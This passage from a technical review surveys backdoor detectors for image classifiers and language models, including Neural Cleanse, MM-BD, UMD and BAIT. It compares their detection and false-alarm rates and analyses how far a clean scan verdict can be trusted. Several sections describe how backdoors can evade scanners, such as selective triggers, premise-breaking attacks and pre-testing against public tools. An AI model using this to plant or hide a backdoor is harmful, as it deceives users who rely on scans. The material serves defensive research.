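| Data set and network | Clean accuracy, noisy copy | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse flags, noisy copies | Neural Cleanse flags, backdoored |
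| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| SVHN, small network | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
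| GTSRB, small network | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Neural Cleanse's advantage was at most 0.20 in any row and averaged 0.14. That average overstates its performance because the advantage is an absolute value, so it is positive even in the four rows where Neural Cleanse flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. In total, it flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. A detector that flagged a third of all models at random would have an average advantage of about 0.17 with groups of this size.

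These results fit the theorem but add little support for it. The trigger is a faint perturbation instead of a small patch, so it probably lies outside Neural Cleanse's threat model, and Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on ordinary patches in deep networks. UNICORN, a later trigger-reconstruction method, did somewhat better, flagging 28 of the backdoored models and 15 of the clean ones, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

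Simply checking clean accuracy might work even better. In the ResNet-18 models, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points, whereas the noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2 points. Anyone who knows what accuracy to expect from such a network would have good reason to be suspicious. The theorem describes very wide layers, so this result doesn't contradict it, but some of these real networks are too small for the guarantee to apply in practice. The test would be much less useful for the vision transformers, which lost less than 1.5 points.

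### What the proofs leave open

The theorems show that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors if the assumptions hold, but not that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning the training data would usually leave detectable traces, because spectral methods, which look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activations, have found such traces.

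*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. Training on those labels is a way of learning the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and recovery of the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

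Kaneko's proof is of limited use to someone scanning a downloaded model because it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be available after an attack but normally aren't when scanning a model.

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, the averaged output barely changes, however the attacker built the model. But the defender needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that makes a larger change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

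Further training on clean data is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues trained networks containing their sparse backdoors for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images, and the results varied widely. The attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN but stayed above 99% for the small network and the ViT on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy recovered quickly in both cases, so a defender who checks only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

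Access to the training data doesn't help a defender detect the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attacker leaves the data untouched. However, a defender with the data and enough computing power can train a new model. A defender who still wants to outsource the training could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company training the model used them to run the agreed algorithm. Such proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself. The defender must also be able to specify the algorithm, which a customer paying for expertise as well as computing power may be unable to do.

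## Later detectors and the premises they rely on

Researchers have since fixed many of these weaknesses, mostly one at a time. Each detector below replaces a premise of Neural Cleanse, ABS or MNTD with another, which an attack or an unusual model can also break.

### FeatureRE: fixed features instead of fixed pixels

A photo filter changes every image differently, but a network with a filter backdoor still has to recognise the filter in all of them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces FeatureRE, a detector that looks for a fixed pattern inside the network. It assumes that the trigger sets a small group of internal features to nearly the same values in every triggered image. If a is the vector of an image's features, m a mask that selects the group and t the fixed values, then triggered images satisfy m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t,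 where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. These images lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice of the feature space.

For each possible target class, FeatureRE trains an image-to-image network to act as the trigger, along with the mask that selects features. It averages the values of the selected features across the transformed images, writes those averages into the features of clean images, and checks whether the rest of the model now predicts the target class. The transformed images must stay close to the originals, the selected features must vary little, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if this procedure sends more than 80% of the images to the target class. It therefore still imposes a size limit, but on the features as well as on the change in the image.

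On average, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly. On CIFAR-10, it detected 18 of 20 filter backdoors and 19 of 20 backdoors with input-dependent triggers, while ABS detected 13 and 3, respectively. The researchers also trained backdoored models to violate FeatureRE's hyperplane assumption. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%, but the models' clean accuracy also fell noticeably, from 94.3% to 87.4%.

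### UMD: groups of class pairs

UMD, a detector by Xiang and colleagues, drops the assumption of a single target class. It assumes that a backdoor uses the same trigger for every pair of source and target classes it affects, so a trigger reconstructed for one infected pair should also work on the others.

UMD reconstructs a trigger for each pair of source and target classes and measures its transferability to every other pair. If the trigger for "cat to dog" makes the model classify 80% of horse images as ships, its transferability to "horse to ship" is 0.8. UMD then searches for a group of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the group and badly outside it. Such a group always exists, even in a clean model, so UMD needs a final test, which compares the median trigger size inside the group with the median outside and therefore still relies on the small-trigger premise.

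UMD detected an average of 91% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 91% on GTSRB and 85% on Imagenette across five types of attack, from all-to-one to random all-to-all. Neural Cleanse detected 31%, 42% and 30%, respectively. UMD also flagged between 10% and 20% of the clean models, although its nominal false alarm rate was 5%.

The same experiments bear on two earlier disputes:

- ABS detected 90% of the all-to-one backdoors in ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, with about 5% of the training set poisoned. Qiu and colleagues had found no signal at 11% or at 1.5% with the same architecture and data set. Xiang and colleagues used labelled models to choose the threshold for ABS, which a defender usually couldn't do, but no choice of threshold would have helped if the scores had been the same for clean and backdoored models. On traffic signs, ABS detected only 35%.
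- MNTD detected none of the random all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, with its cut-off set for a 5% false alarm rate. Xu and colleagues had reported an AUC of 98.6% for all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10.

UMD detected 80% of one-to-one backdoors, which affect a single class pair, even though it always selects at least two pairs and so should have missed them. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to collateral damage, in which the trigger also makes the model misclassify images from classes that the attacker didn't mean to affect. Reducing collateral damage should therefore make a backdoor harder to detect.

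### MM-BD: how large a margin a class can reach

Reconstructing a trigger requires some idea of what triggers look like. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, skip the reconstruction. For each class t, their detector searches for an input z that maximises the margin

g_t(z) − max g_k(z), where the maximum runs over all the other classes k

and g_k(z) is the logit of class k. The input can be anything, including something that looks like noise. MM-BD starts from several random inputs, keeps the largest margin for each class, and flags the model if one class's margin is an outlier.

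MM-BD assumes that a network overfits to its trigger, which lets the target class reach a larger margin than any ordinary class. This assumption doesn't specify the trigger's size or form, and the method needs no clean images. MM-BD also compares classes within one model, so longer training, which may have inflated MNTD's scores, should matter less if it raises all the margins together. But the test still needs ordinary classes for comparison, and the MM-BD paper claims the larger margin only for backdoors with a high enough attack success rate.

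### BAN: disturbing many neurons at once

*BAN* (2024) adds a small amount of noise to the weights of many neurons at once, whereas ABS would have to try groups of neurons one after another. BAN uses gradients to choose the noise that most increases the model's errors on clean images. The premise is that this noise activates a backdoor, so a backdoored model mostly misclassifies images as the target class, while a clean model is less sensitive to the noise. The pruning method ANP relies on much the same sensitivity.

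BAN assumes that a backdoor is easier to activate than the model's natural weaknesses, but it doesn't require a single neuron that can flip the prediction. A clean model with one fragile class could violate this assumption, and so could a model with a backdoor like Grond, which avoids prominent neurons.

### Class subspace orthogonalization, step by step

MM-BD has a problem similar to the one ABS had with antlers. If one ordinary class has very distinctive features, a clean network can be extremely confident about it, and its margin may match or exceed that of a backdoor's target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) starts from the observation that the target class gets its margin from both its natural features and the trigger, whereas an ordinary class has only its natural features. If the search can't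 use natural features, the ordinary classes should lose nearly all their margin, while the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

They first show this for a linear classifier, which scores class k by w_k · y, the dot product of a weight vector and a feature vector. They assume that w_k is a weighted sum of class k's training examples, and that the target class's sum also includes a triggered example. The detector looks for the unit-length feature vector with the highest score.

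A made-up classifier has three features: antlers, wings and a white square, which is the trigger. The weights for "deer" are (9, 0, 0), and those for "airplane", the target class, are (0, 5, 3). With no other restriction, the highest score a unit-length feature vector can reach equals the length of the class's weight vector, which is 9 for "deer" and √(25 + 9), or about 5.8, for "airplane". A detector that looks for the highest score would wrongly pick "deer". If the feature vector must also be orthogonal to the natural features of the class under scrutiny, the highest score for "deer" drops to 0 without antlers, while "airplane" still reaches 3 from the white square.

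Deep networks don't come with labelled features, so the method has to find them. Let A be the part of the network up to the last convolutional layer and B the rest. The procedure for a class t has three steps.

1. Using ten clean images x of the class, learn a mask v_t with values between 0 and 1 that minimises the sum over those images of

   ℓ(B(A(x) ⊙ v_t), t) − ℓ(B(A(x) ⊙ (1 − v_t)), t)

   where ℓ is the classification loss. The first term is low when the features that the mask keeps are enough to identify the class. The second makes the total low when the remaining features are not enough.

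2. Measure how much a candidate input z resembles the class's natural features:

   C_t(z) = average over x of max(0, cos(A(z), v_t ⊙ A(x)))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. Taking the maximum with 0 means that vectors pointing in opposite directions add no reward.

3. Search for the input that minimises

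   −[g_t(z) − max g_k(z)] + λ · C_t(z)

   and record the margin it reaches.

With λ = 0, the third formula is MM-BD's. Yang and colleagues use λ = 400, so a rise of 0.1 in C_t cancels a 40-unit gain in margin. Here, unlike in the linear example, a penalty only encourages orthogonality, so some natural features can get through. The detector repeats the procedure for every class and, as before, looks for an outlier among the margins.

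The same penalty can be added to other detectors. In Neural Cleanse, it discourages reconstructed triggers that resemble the class's natural features, but detection still depends on the size of the mask.

The method's premise is that the trigger's features differ from the natural features of the target class. Yang and colleagues measured this difference on CIFAR-10. In a late layer, images with an ordinary patch had an average similarity of 0.32 to the target class's natural features, compared with 0.56 for clean images of that class. For Bpp, a trigger that reduces an image's colour depth, the figures were 0.63 and 0.73, the narrowest gap of the eight attacks. The method also detected Bpp least often among the all-to-one backdoors.

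### The gain over MM-BD

For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models and compared them with ten clean ones. They ran every detector five times on each model from different random starting points, which gave 50 runs per group. A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class. They used the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time, which for the ordinary patch was 0.1%. The table shows the share of successful runs on CIFAR-10 for the seven attacks tested in both all-to-one and one-to-one form.

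| Trigger | All-to-one, MM-BD | All-to-one, with suppression | One-to-one, MM-BD | One-to-one, with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 82% | 92% | 66% | 96% |
| Faint chessboard | 100% | 100% | 32% | 78% |
| One altered pixel | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Faint patch | 98% | 100% | 52% | 84% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 90% | 88% | 0% | 20% |
| Input-dependent | 76% | 84% | 10% | 48% |
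| Reduced colour depth (Bpp) | 0% | 36% | 0% | 36% |
| Average | 78% | 86% | 33% | 66% |

Suppressing natural features doubled the average detection rate for one-to-one attacks and raised the pass rate for clean models from 86% to 96%. Miller and Kesidis also helped develop MM-BD, so they are unlikely to have put it at a disadvantage in the comparison by using it carelessly.

The new method flagged clean models in 14% of the runs on GTSRB and 12% on 40 classes of TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse did so in 28% of the runs on CIFAR-10, 38% on GTSRB and 90% on TinyImageNet. Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. The five runs repeat the search on the same model, so they show how much the starting point matters but don't replace testing more models.

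UNICORN, a successor to FeatureRE from the same team, also did badly on CIFAR-10. It detected the all-to-one patch in 54% of the runs but also flagged clean models in 48%, so it barely distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. Yang and colleagues note that UNICORN's developers had reported 95% for this attack at a poisoning rate of 5%. Their own method also improves at higher poisoning rates. With 10% of the training set poisoned, it detected Bpp in 88% of the runs, up from 36%.

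The choice of λ may make the results look slightly better than they would be in practice. On CIFAR-10, a λ of 400 did at least as well as any of the other four values on both clean and backdoored models, and at a λ of 100, detection of the one-to-one patch fell from 96% to 70%. A defender with one model and no labelled examples can't run that comparison.

### Backdoors with few source classes

Yang and colleagues conclude that, when poisoning rates are about equal, a backdoor with one or a few source classes is harder to detect than an all-to-one backdoor. The averages for CIFAR-10 support this, although the poisoning rates were equal for only three of the seven attacks. Results for the other data sets are less clear. On GTSRB, the method detected the all-to-one patch in 78% of runs and the patch with seven source classes in 92%, but the seven-class version had 32 times the poisoning rate.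 On TinyImageNet, where the poisoning rates were closer, the two forms of the patch were about equally easy to detect. The seven-class form was easier to detect for the chessboard trigger and harder for the single-pixel-style trigger.

An experiment on the trigger's unintended effects on other classes provides much stronger evidence. The ordinary one-to-one patch on CIFAR-10 also sent 54% of triggered images from the other classes into the target class, so it accidentally acted as a partial all-to-one backdoor. Yang and colleagues then added triggered images with correct labels to the training data, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger on classes the attacker doesn't want to affect.

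| Correctly labelled triggered images, share of training set | Collateral damage | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 54% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 29% | 94% | 76% |
| 0.10% | 25% | 92% | 70% |
| 0.20% | 12% | 87% | 62% |
| 0.30% | 12% | 89% | 46% |

The detection rate fell by half as the backdoor became more selective, with almost no loss to the attacker. At the 0.10% level, MM-BD without suppression detected 40%. These detectors apparently catch source-specific backdoors largely because the triggers also work on inputs from other classes. The same concern applies to UMD, which, according to its paper, relies on this collateral damage to detect one-to-one attacks.

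Detection was also harder on other architectures. For the selective version of the patch, the detection rate was 36% on VGG-16 and 20% on a vision transformer, and MM-BD detected none.

Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", so that the trigger would share the natural features that the penalty suppresses. The detector still succeeded in at least 90% of the runs. An older attack, which trains the network to make triggered and clean images look alike in its internal features, was far more effective. The new method detected it in 40% of the runs, and MM-BD detected it in none.

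### Reference models with a known recipe

None of these methods looks for a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a whole kind of natural image instead of an added pattern. For example, a model might label every picture of fruit as a horse. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) detects such backdoors by giving the defender much more information. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training company, supplies the data and knows the complete training recipe. The authority then trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored reference models with the same recipe and checks how far the delivered model is from the clean ones.

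The most reliable version compares two models by feeding both the same images and computing 1 minus the cosine between their logit vectors for each image. The cosine ignores the overall size of the logits, which may contribute to MNTD's failures. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of the per-image values, and a model's score is its median distance from the clean references. The cut-off for this score is also derived from the reference models.

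The score is the share of backdoored models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. With ordinary training, the method scored 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette when it used the test images. It scored 1.00 when the authority ordered models trained to resist small image perturbations. In a harder test that included adaptive attacks, the best version of the method scored 0.72 with a pool of 180 reference models, and Universal Litmus Patterns scored 0.28.

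The reference models resemble the target, as MNTD assumes, because the authority dictates by contract how both are trained. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a company that cuts costs by training for fewer passes could set off a false alarm, and that the method can't test a service built on the company's private data. They put the cost at about a hundred times that of training a single model. The method makes sense for auditing a supplier, who must not know that the order is a test. It makes little sense for checking a downloaded model, because anyone who could carry it out would already have 14 clean models to use instead.

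### What carries over to language models

A language model that only sorts text into a few categories has a list of classes, like an image classifier, so a scanner can still search for a trigger for each class. However, words are discrete, so the scanner can't change one gradually into another as it can with pixel values. It can instead search the continuous vectors that represent words inside the model, but the best vector may not correspond to any word. Berta and colleagues mention SemInv, a detector for text models that constrains the meaning of the triggers it reconstructs.

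Backdoors are much harder to detect in chatbots and other text generators. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers and as many possible five-token answers. Neural Cleanse, UMD, MM-BD and class subspace orthogonalization all compare a class or a class pair with the others, but a text generator has too many possible answers to list and compare this way.

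More basically, the small-trigger premise doesn't separate backdoored chatbots from clean ones. A clean chatbot follows instructions, so a short request to repeat a sentence will make it produce almost any sentence. Clean models can also have large margins, because they can assign nearly all the probability to one continuation of a famous quotation. FeatureRE's premise looks more portable, since a language model has internal features that a trigger could set to fixed values, but the search still needs a target output.

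*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A text generator predicts each token from those before it, so poisoning also teaches the model to predict each token of the attacker's answer from the previous ones. BAIT assumes that this link is strong enough to detect without the trigger. It adds a possible first token after ordinary prompts, lets the model continue, and looks for a continuation that stays unusually probable whatever the prompt. This requires trying on the order of 50,000 first tokens instead of 3 × 10²³ triggers, and the scanner needs only the model's output probabilities.

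Shen and colleagues report that BAIT outperformed five other detectors on 153 language models. But BAIT relies on the premise that the attacker wants the model to produce a particular piece of text. This premise fits the fixed-response backdoors in the TrojAI round for large language models. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, or argue for one side of a dispute in different words each time, might not leave any single continuation for BAIT to find.

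## How much a clean verdict should be trusted

A scanner's detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags. Someone whose downloaded model has passed a scan needs to know the probability that it has a backdoor anyway. That probability depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate, how common backdoored models are, and how many of the backdoors break the scanner's assumptions. Nobody knows the last of these, which can matter more than all the others.

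### From detection rates to probabilities

Suppose that 1% of the models in a repository are backdoored, and that a scanner flags 90% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones. These are made-up figures, and fairly generous ones given the results so far. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 |

Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about 0.1%, which is roughly a tenth of the risk before the test. Of the 585 models flagged, 90 have a backdoor, or about 15%. That share is low because clean models are so much more common that the small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers the models with real backdoors.

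This assumes that every backdoor fits the premise. A backdoor that breaks it makes the model look clean to the scanner, so the scanner flags such a model only as often as it flags a clean one, 5% of the time. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate for backdoors that fit the premise, f the false alarm rate, and q the share of backdoors that break the premise. The scanner then misses a share m of all backdoored models:

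m = (1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − f)

and the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean verdict is

p · m / (p · m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

| Backdoors that break the premise (q) | Missed (m) | Risk after a clean verdict | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.11% | 15% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.20% | 14% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.56% | 9% |
| 100% | 95% | 1.00% | 1% |

If only a tenth of backdoors break the premise, the risk remaining after a clean verdict nearly doubles. If half of them do, the verdict removes less than half of the risk, and if all do, it removes none. When half break the premise, raising the detection rate for the other half from 90% to 99% lowers the remaining risk only from 0.56% to 0.51%.

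The 1% is a guess, but whatever the true figure is, a clean verdict multiplies the odds of a backdoor by m / (1 − f). That factor is 0.11 in the first row, 0.55 in the third and 1 in the last.

Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on deep networks, where it missed five of eight backdoored models and passed six of eight clean ones. The factor is therefore (5/8) / (6/8), or 0.83, so a clean verdict would lower a risk of 1% only to 0.83%. Sixteen models are too few for a precise estimate, but 0.83% is far above 0.11%.

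### An unknown share, partly up to the attacker

Measuring q would require a representative sample of the backdoored models that real attackers release. A survey that relies on scanners would undercount the backdoors that scanners miss.

Attackers also influence q. Veldanda and Garg describe an asymmetric advantage: the attacker picks the type of backdoor and its effect after the defender has settled on a method. An attacker who has read about Neural Cleanse can choose a photo filter as the trigger. If repositories began scanning every upload, attackers whose models kept getting rejected would have a reason to switch to another type of backdoor, which would raise q and make earlier detection rates out of date.

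Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a detector that searches the training data needs a premise. They show that, without assumptions about the structure of that data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. If every stop sign in a data set had a sticker, the sticker would be a feature of stop signs. Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A different premise changes which backdoors count towards q but never removes them all.

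Researchers build their own test sets, so published detection rates give d for the attacks tested but little information about q. Averaging the rates also hides differences between attack types. A scanner that always detects nine types of attack and never detects a tenth has the same 90% average as one that detects each type 90% of the time. An attacker can always evade the first scanner by using the tenth type.

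Even small changes to a familiar attack can affect how much a clean verdict should be trusted. Yan and colleagues first tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO, which reconstructs trigger words, flagged 81% of the backdoored models and passed 96% of the clean ones, so a clean verdict would lower a 1% risk of a backdoor to about 0.2%. DBS, which also reconstructs triggers, flagged 69% and passed 83%. A meta-classifier based on statistics of the model's weights also flagged 69% and passed every clean model.

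Researchers trained backdoored language models on film reviews and on hate speech, varying how intensively the models learnt from the poisoned data. Both lighter and heavier training than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of data set, trigger type and detector. On the hate-speech data, heavier training could reduce the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%. A clean verdict from the same detector could therefore rule out a backdoor or give no evidence against one, depending on how intensively the model was trained.

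Yan and colleagues examined one of these attacks more closely. After light training, the real trigger worked less decisively, with a loss of about 5.0 compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search that found the trigger might not flag it. After heavy training, even close approximations of the trigger had no effect, so the search had no gradient to follow. They tested only one architecture and don't report false alarms for these tests.

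### What researchers test

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), the November 2025 review of defence evaluations, indicates where published figures come from. It covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and over a million photographs. Most papers used three data sets, one to three types of model and one to five attacks. Patches and blended triggers were the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021.

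About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The introduction's claim that researchers "almost never" test against one seems inconsistent with that count. Most of the papers did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

The experiments behind the review covered 15 defences, five attacks, four architectures, three data sets and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They took more than 170 days of computing time. Most of the defences clean the training data, change the training or repair the model, so the results show how much backdoor attacks still succeed afterwards and how much clean accuracy is left. These are averages at a poisoning rate of 5%:

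| Defence | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metasift (selects clean training data) | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| NAD (repairs the model) | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU (repairs the model) | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it left models with a clean accuracy of 0.1%. Metasift ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 and worked almost perfectly on ImageNet. The comparison isn't exact, because two of the five attacks failed on ImageNet even without a defence, but that can hardly explain NAD's loss of clean accuracy.

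The defences' success also depended on the model's architecture. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% for one convolutional network but only to about 51% for a vision transformer. Across ten runs of one experiment with nothing changed, the remaining attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

These results can't be converted into a miss rate for scanners. The review includes a smaller test of three scanners, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, on ten poisoned models. They generally detected patches but missed Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. The review mentions no clean models in this test, so it gives no false-alarm rate, which a user also needs. All the defences ran with their default settings, which the researchers acknowledge probably made several of them look worse than they could be.

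An earlier *SoK* from 2023, by some of the same people, examined the attacks instead, using 11,120 backdoored image classifiers, most with square patches of different sizes, colours and positions. Patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate. For AlexNet on MNIST, the attack success rate could rise from around 10% to 80% when the patch's sides grew from 6% to 8% of the image's. Attackers therefore have a reason to use larger triggers even if they aren't trying to evade Neural Cleanse. But a patch with sides of 8% covers only 0.64% of the image, so an effective trigger can be far smaller than those on which Neural Cleanse fails.

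The same study ran Neural Cleanse on the most successful version of each attack on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Patch | Slight warping (WaNet) | Input-dependent trigger (SSBA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | flagged | missed | flagged, several targets |
| VGG | missed | flagged, target unclear | flagged, several targets |
| GoogLeNet | flagged, wrong target | missed | missed |
| ResNet | flagged | flagged, target unclear | flagged, several targets |

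Neural Cleanse flagged eight of the 12 models but correctly identified the target class in only two. Some of the other six alarms may have had little to do with the backdoor. The study includes 60 clean models but does not report Neural Cleanse's verdicts on them, so readers cannot check this.

The missed patch on VGG is the strangest result, because Liu and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse detects every patch of up to 4% on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, and this patch was much smaller. One difference is that the networks with the missed patch had already been trained on ImageNet, and most of their layers stayed fixed while they learnt the new task. A user who searched the literature for small patches on VGG and CIFAR-10 would find both detections and misses.

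### Running several detectors

If one scanner misses 10% of backdoored models, a second might catch what the first missed. If scanners with that miss rate fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Adding scanners also increases false alarms. If the user rejects a model when any scanner flags it, a false alarm rate of 5% per scanner becomes 9.8% for two and 14.3% for three.

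The weak point in combining scanners is the assumption that their errors are independent. The table shows the risk that a model has a backdoor after every scanner has passed it, given a 1% risk before scanning and the same detection and false alarm rates as before.

| Scanners | No backdoor breaks a premise | Half break each premise, independently | The same half break every premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
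| 1 | 0.11% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.011% | 0.31% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.17% | 0.50% |

In the last column, two extra scanners barely lower the risk. They catch the backdoors that fit the premises but that the first scanner missed, and there were few of those. About 90% of the backdoored models that pass the first scanner break its premise, and in this column they break the other scanners' premises too. Adding more scanners wouldn't get the risk below 0.5%.

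The middle column is more encouraging and supports combining scanners that make different assumptions. Yan and colleagues found some evidence for this. Models with heavier backdoor training were better at evading DBS and the meta-classifier, while those with lighter training were better at evading PICCOLO, so one scanner might catch an attacker who had prepared for another.

But single attacks that break several premises do exist. An all-to-all backdoor is outside the scope of both Neural Cleanse and ABS, and the horizontal class backdoor evaded both of them and MNTD. Veldanda and Garg compared a wider mix of defences on nine attacks, including an input filter and methods that repair the model. They counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20%. Neural Cleanse managed this for three attacks, though for two of them they had to tell it the target class. Four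 attacks beat everything they tried: an all-to-all backdoor, a photo filter, the trigger made of a triangle and a square, and a face-recognition model with three triggers that each led to a different class. (STRIP came close on the triangle and square, letting through 22% of the triggered images.)

Running extra scanners also helps little against an attacker who tests models on the public scanners first and releases only one that passes.

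Other kinds of safeguard probably add more than another scanner would. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, recommends checking where a model and its data come from, filtering inputs while the model is in use, and monitoring its behaviour for anomalies. A record of who trained the model doesn't depend on the size of the trigger or the number of neurons involved, though it does assume that the people named are honest and that nobody has tampered with their work.

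### What a detector's report should state

A user can apply the formula only if a scanner's developers publish the right numbers. They should report detection rates separately for each type of attack, along with the architectures, data sets and poisoning rates used in the tests. The 2025 *SoK* recommends variety over quantity, so testing a patch attack, a warping attack and an attack on the weights is better than testing ten kinds of patch. It also recommends repeating runs, testing against an adaptive attacker, and putting equal effort into tuning the new method and its competitors. Veldanda and Garg would also have researchers vary the attacker's training settings to look for ones that defeat the defence.

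The developers should fix the threshold before they see the test models, and publish it. MNTD's median cut-off shows what can happen otherwise.

False alarm rates need more attention than they get. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for fine-tuned language models whose threshold was the highest score from a set of clean models. The detector produced no false alarms on clean models trained in the same way, but when the learning rate was a quarter as high, two clean models scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms without adding any among the six clean models, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The paper acknowledges that the original false alarm rate came from a single training recipe, and a model from the internet will usually have been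 trained with a different one.

The number of clean models also matters. *Patronus* (2025), a defence for pretrained language models, raised no false alarms on 15 clean models. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 18% would do the same about one time in 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 18%. With ten clean models, a common number in this field, the upper limit would be 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, developers would need 59 clean models with no false alarms, and to show that it is below 1%, they would need 299. Rates should also be reported separately for tasks with few and many classes, since the number of classes can affect how often Neural Cleanse raises a false alarm.

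A high false alarm rate can be acceptable, depending on what happens to the flagged models. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that its detector passed only three-quarters of clean models. If 1% of models were backdoored, its alarms would be right at most 4% of the time, even if it caught every backdoor. But the method also repairs the models it flags, and repairing the 12 clean models it wrongly flagged lowered their clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and never by more than 4.7. That loss may be acceptable to someone who would repair the model anyway, but the false alarm rate would be far too high for a repository that bans anyone who uploads a flagged model.

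With these numbers, a user could act on a clean verdict, which might read: "This scanner found no small patch trigger with a single target class. At this threshold, it flagged 54 of 60 ResNet-18 models with such a trigger, at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and 3 of 100 clean models from five training recipes. We have not tested it on photo filters, source-specific backdoors or other architectures." For the attacks it covers, that verdict would cut the odds of a backdoor to about a tenth of what they were before the scan. The user should assume the odds are unchanged for the untested cases.
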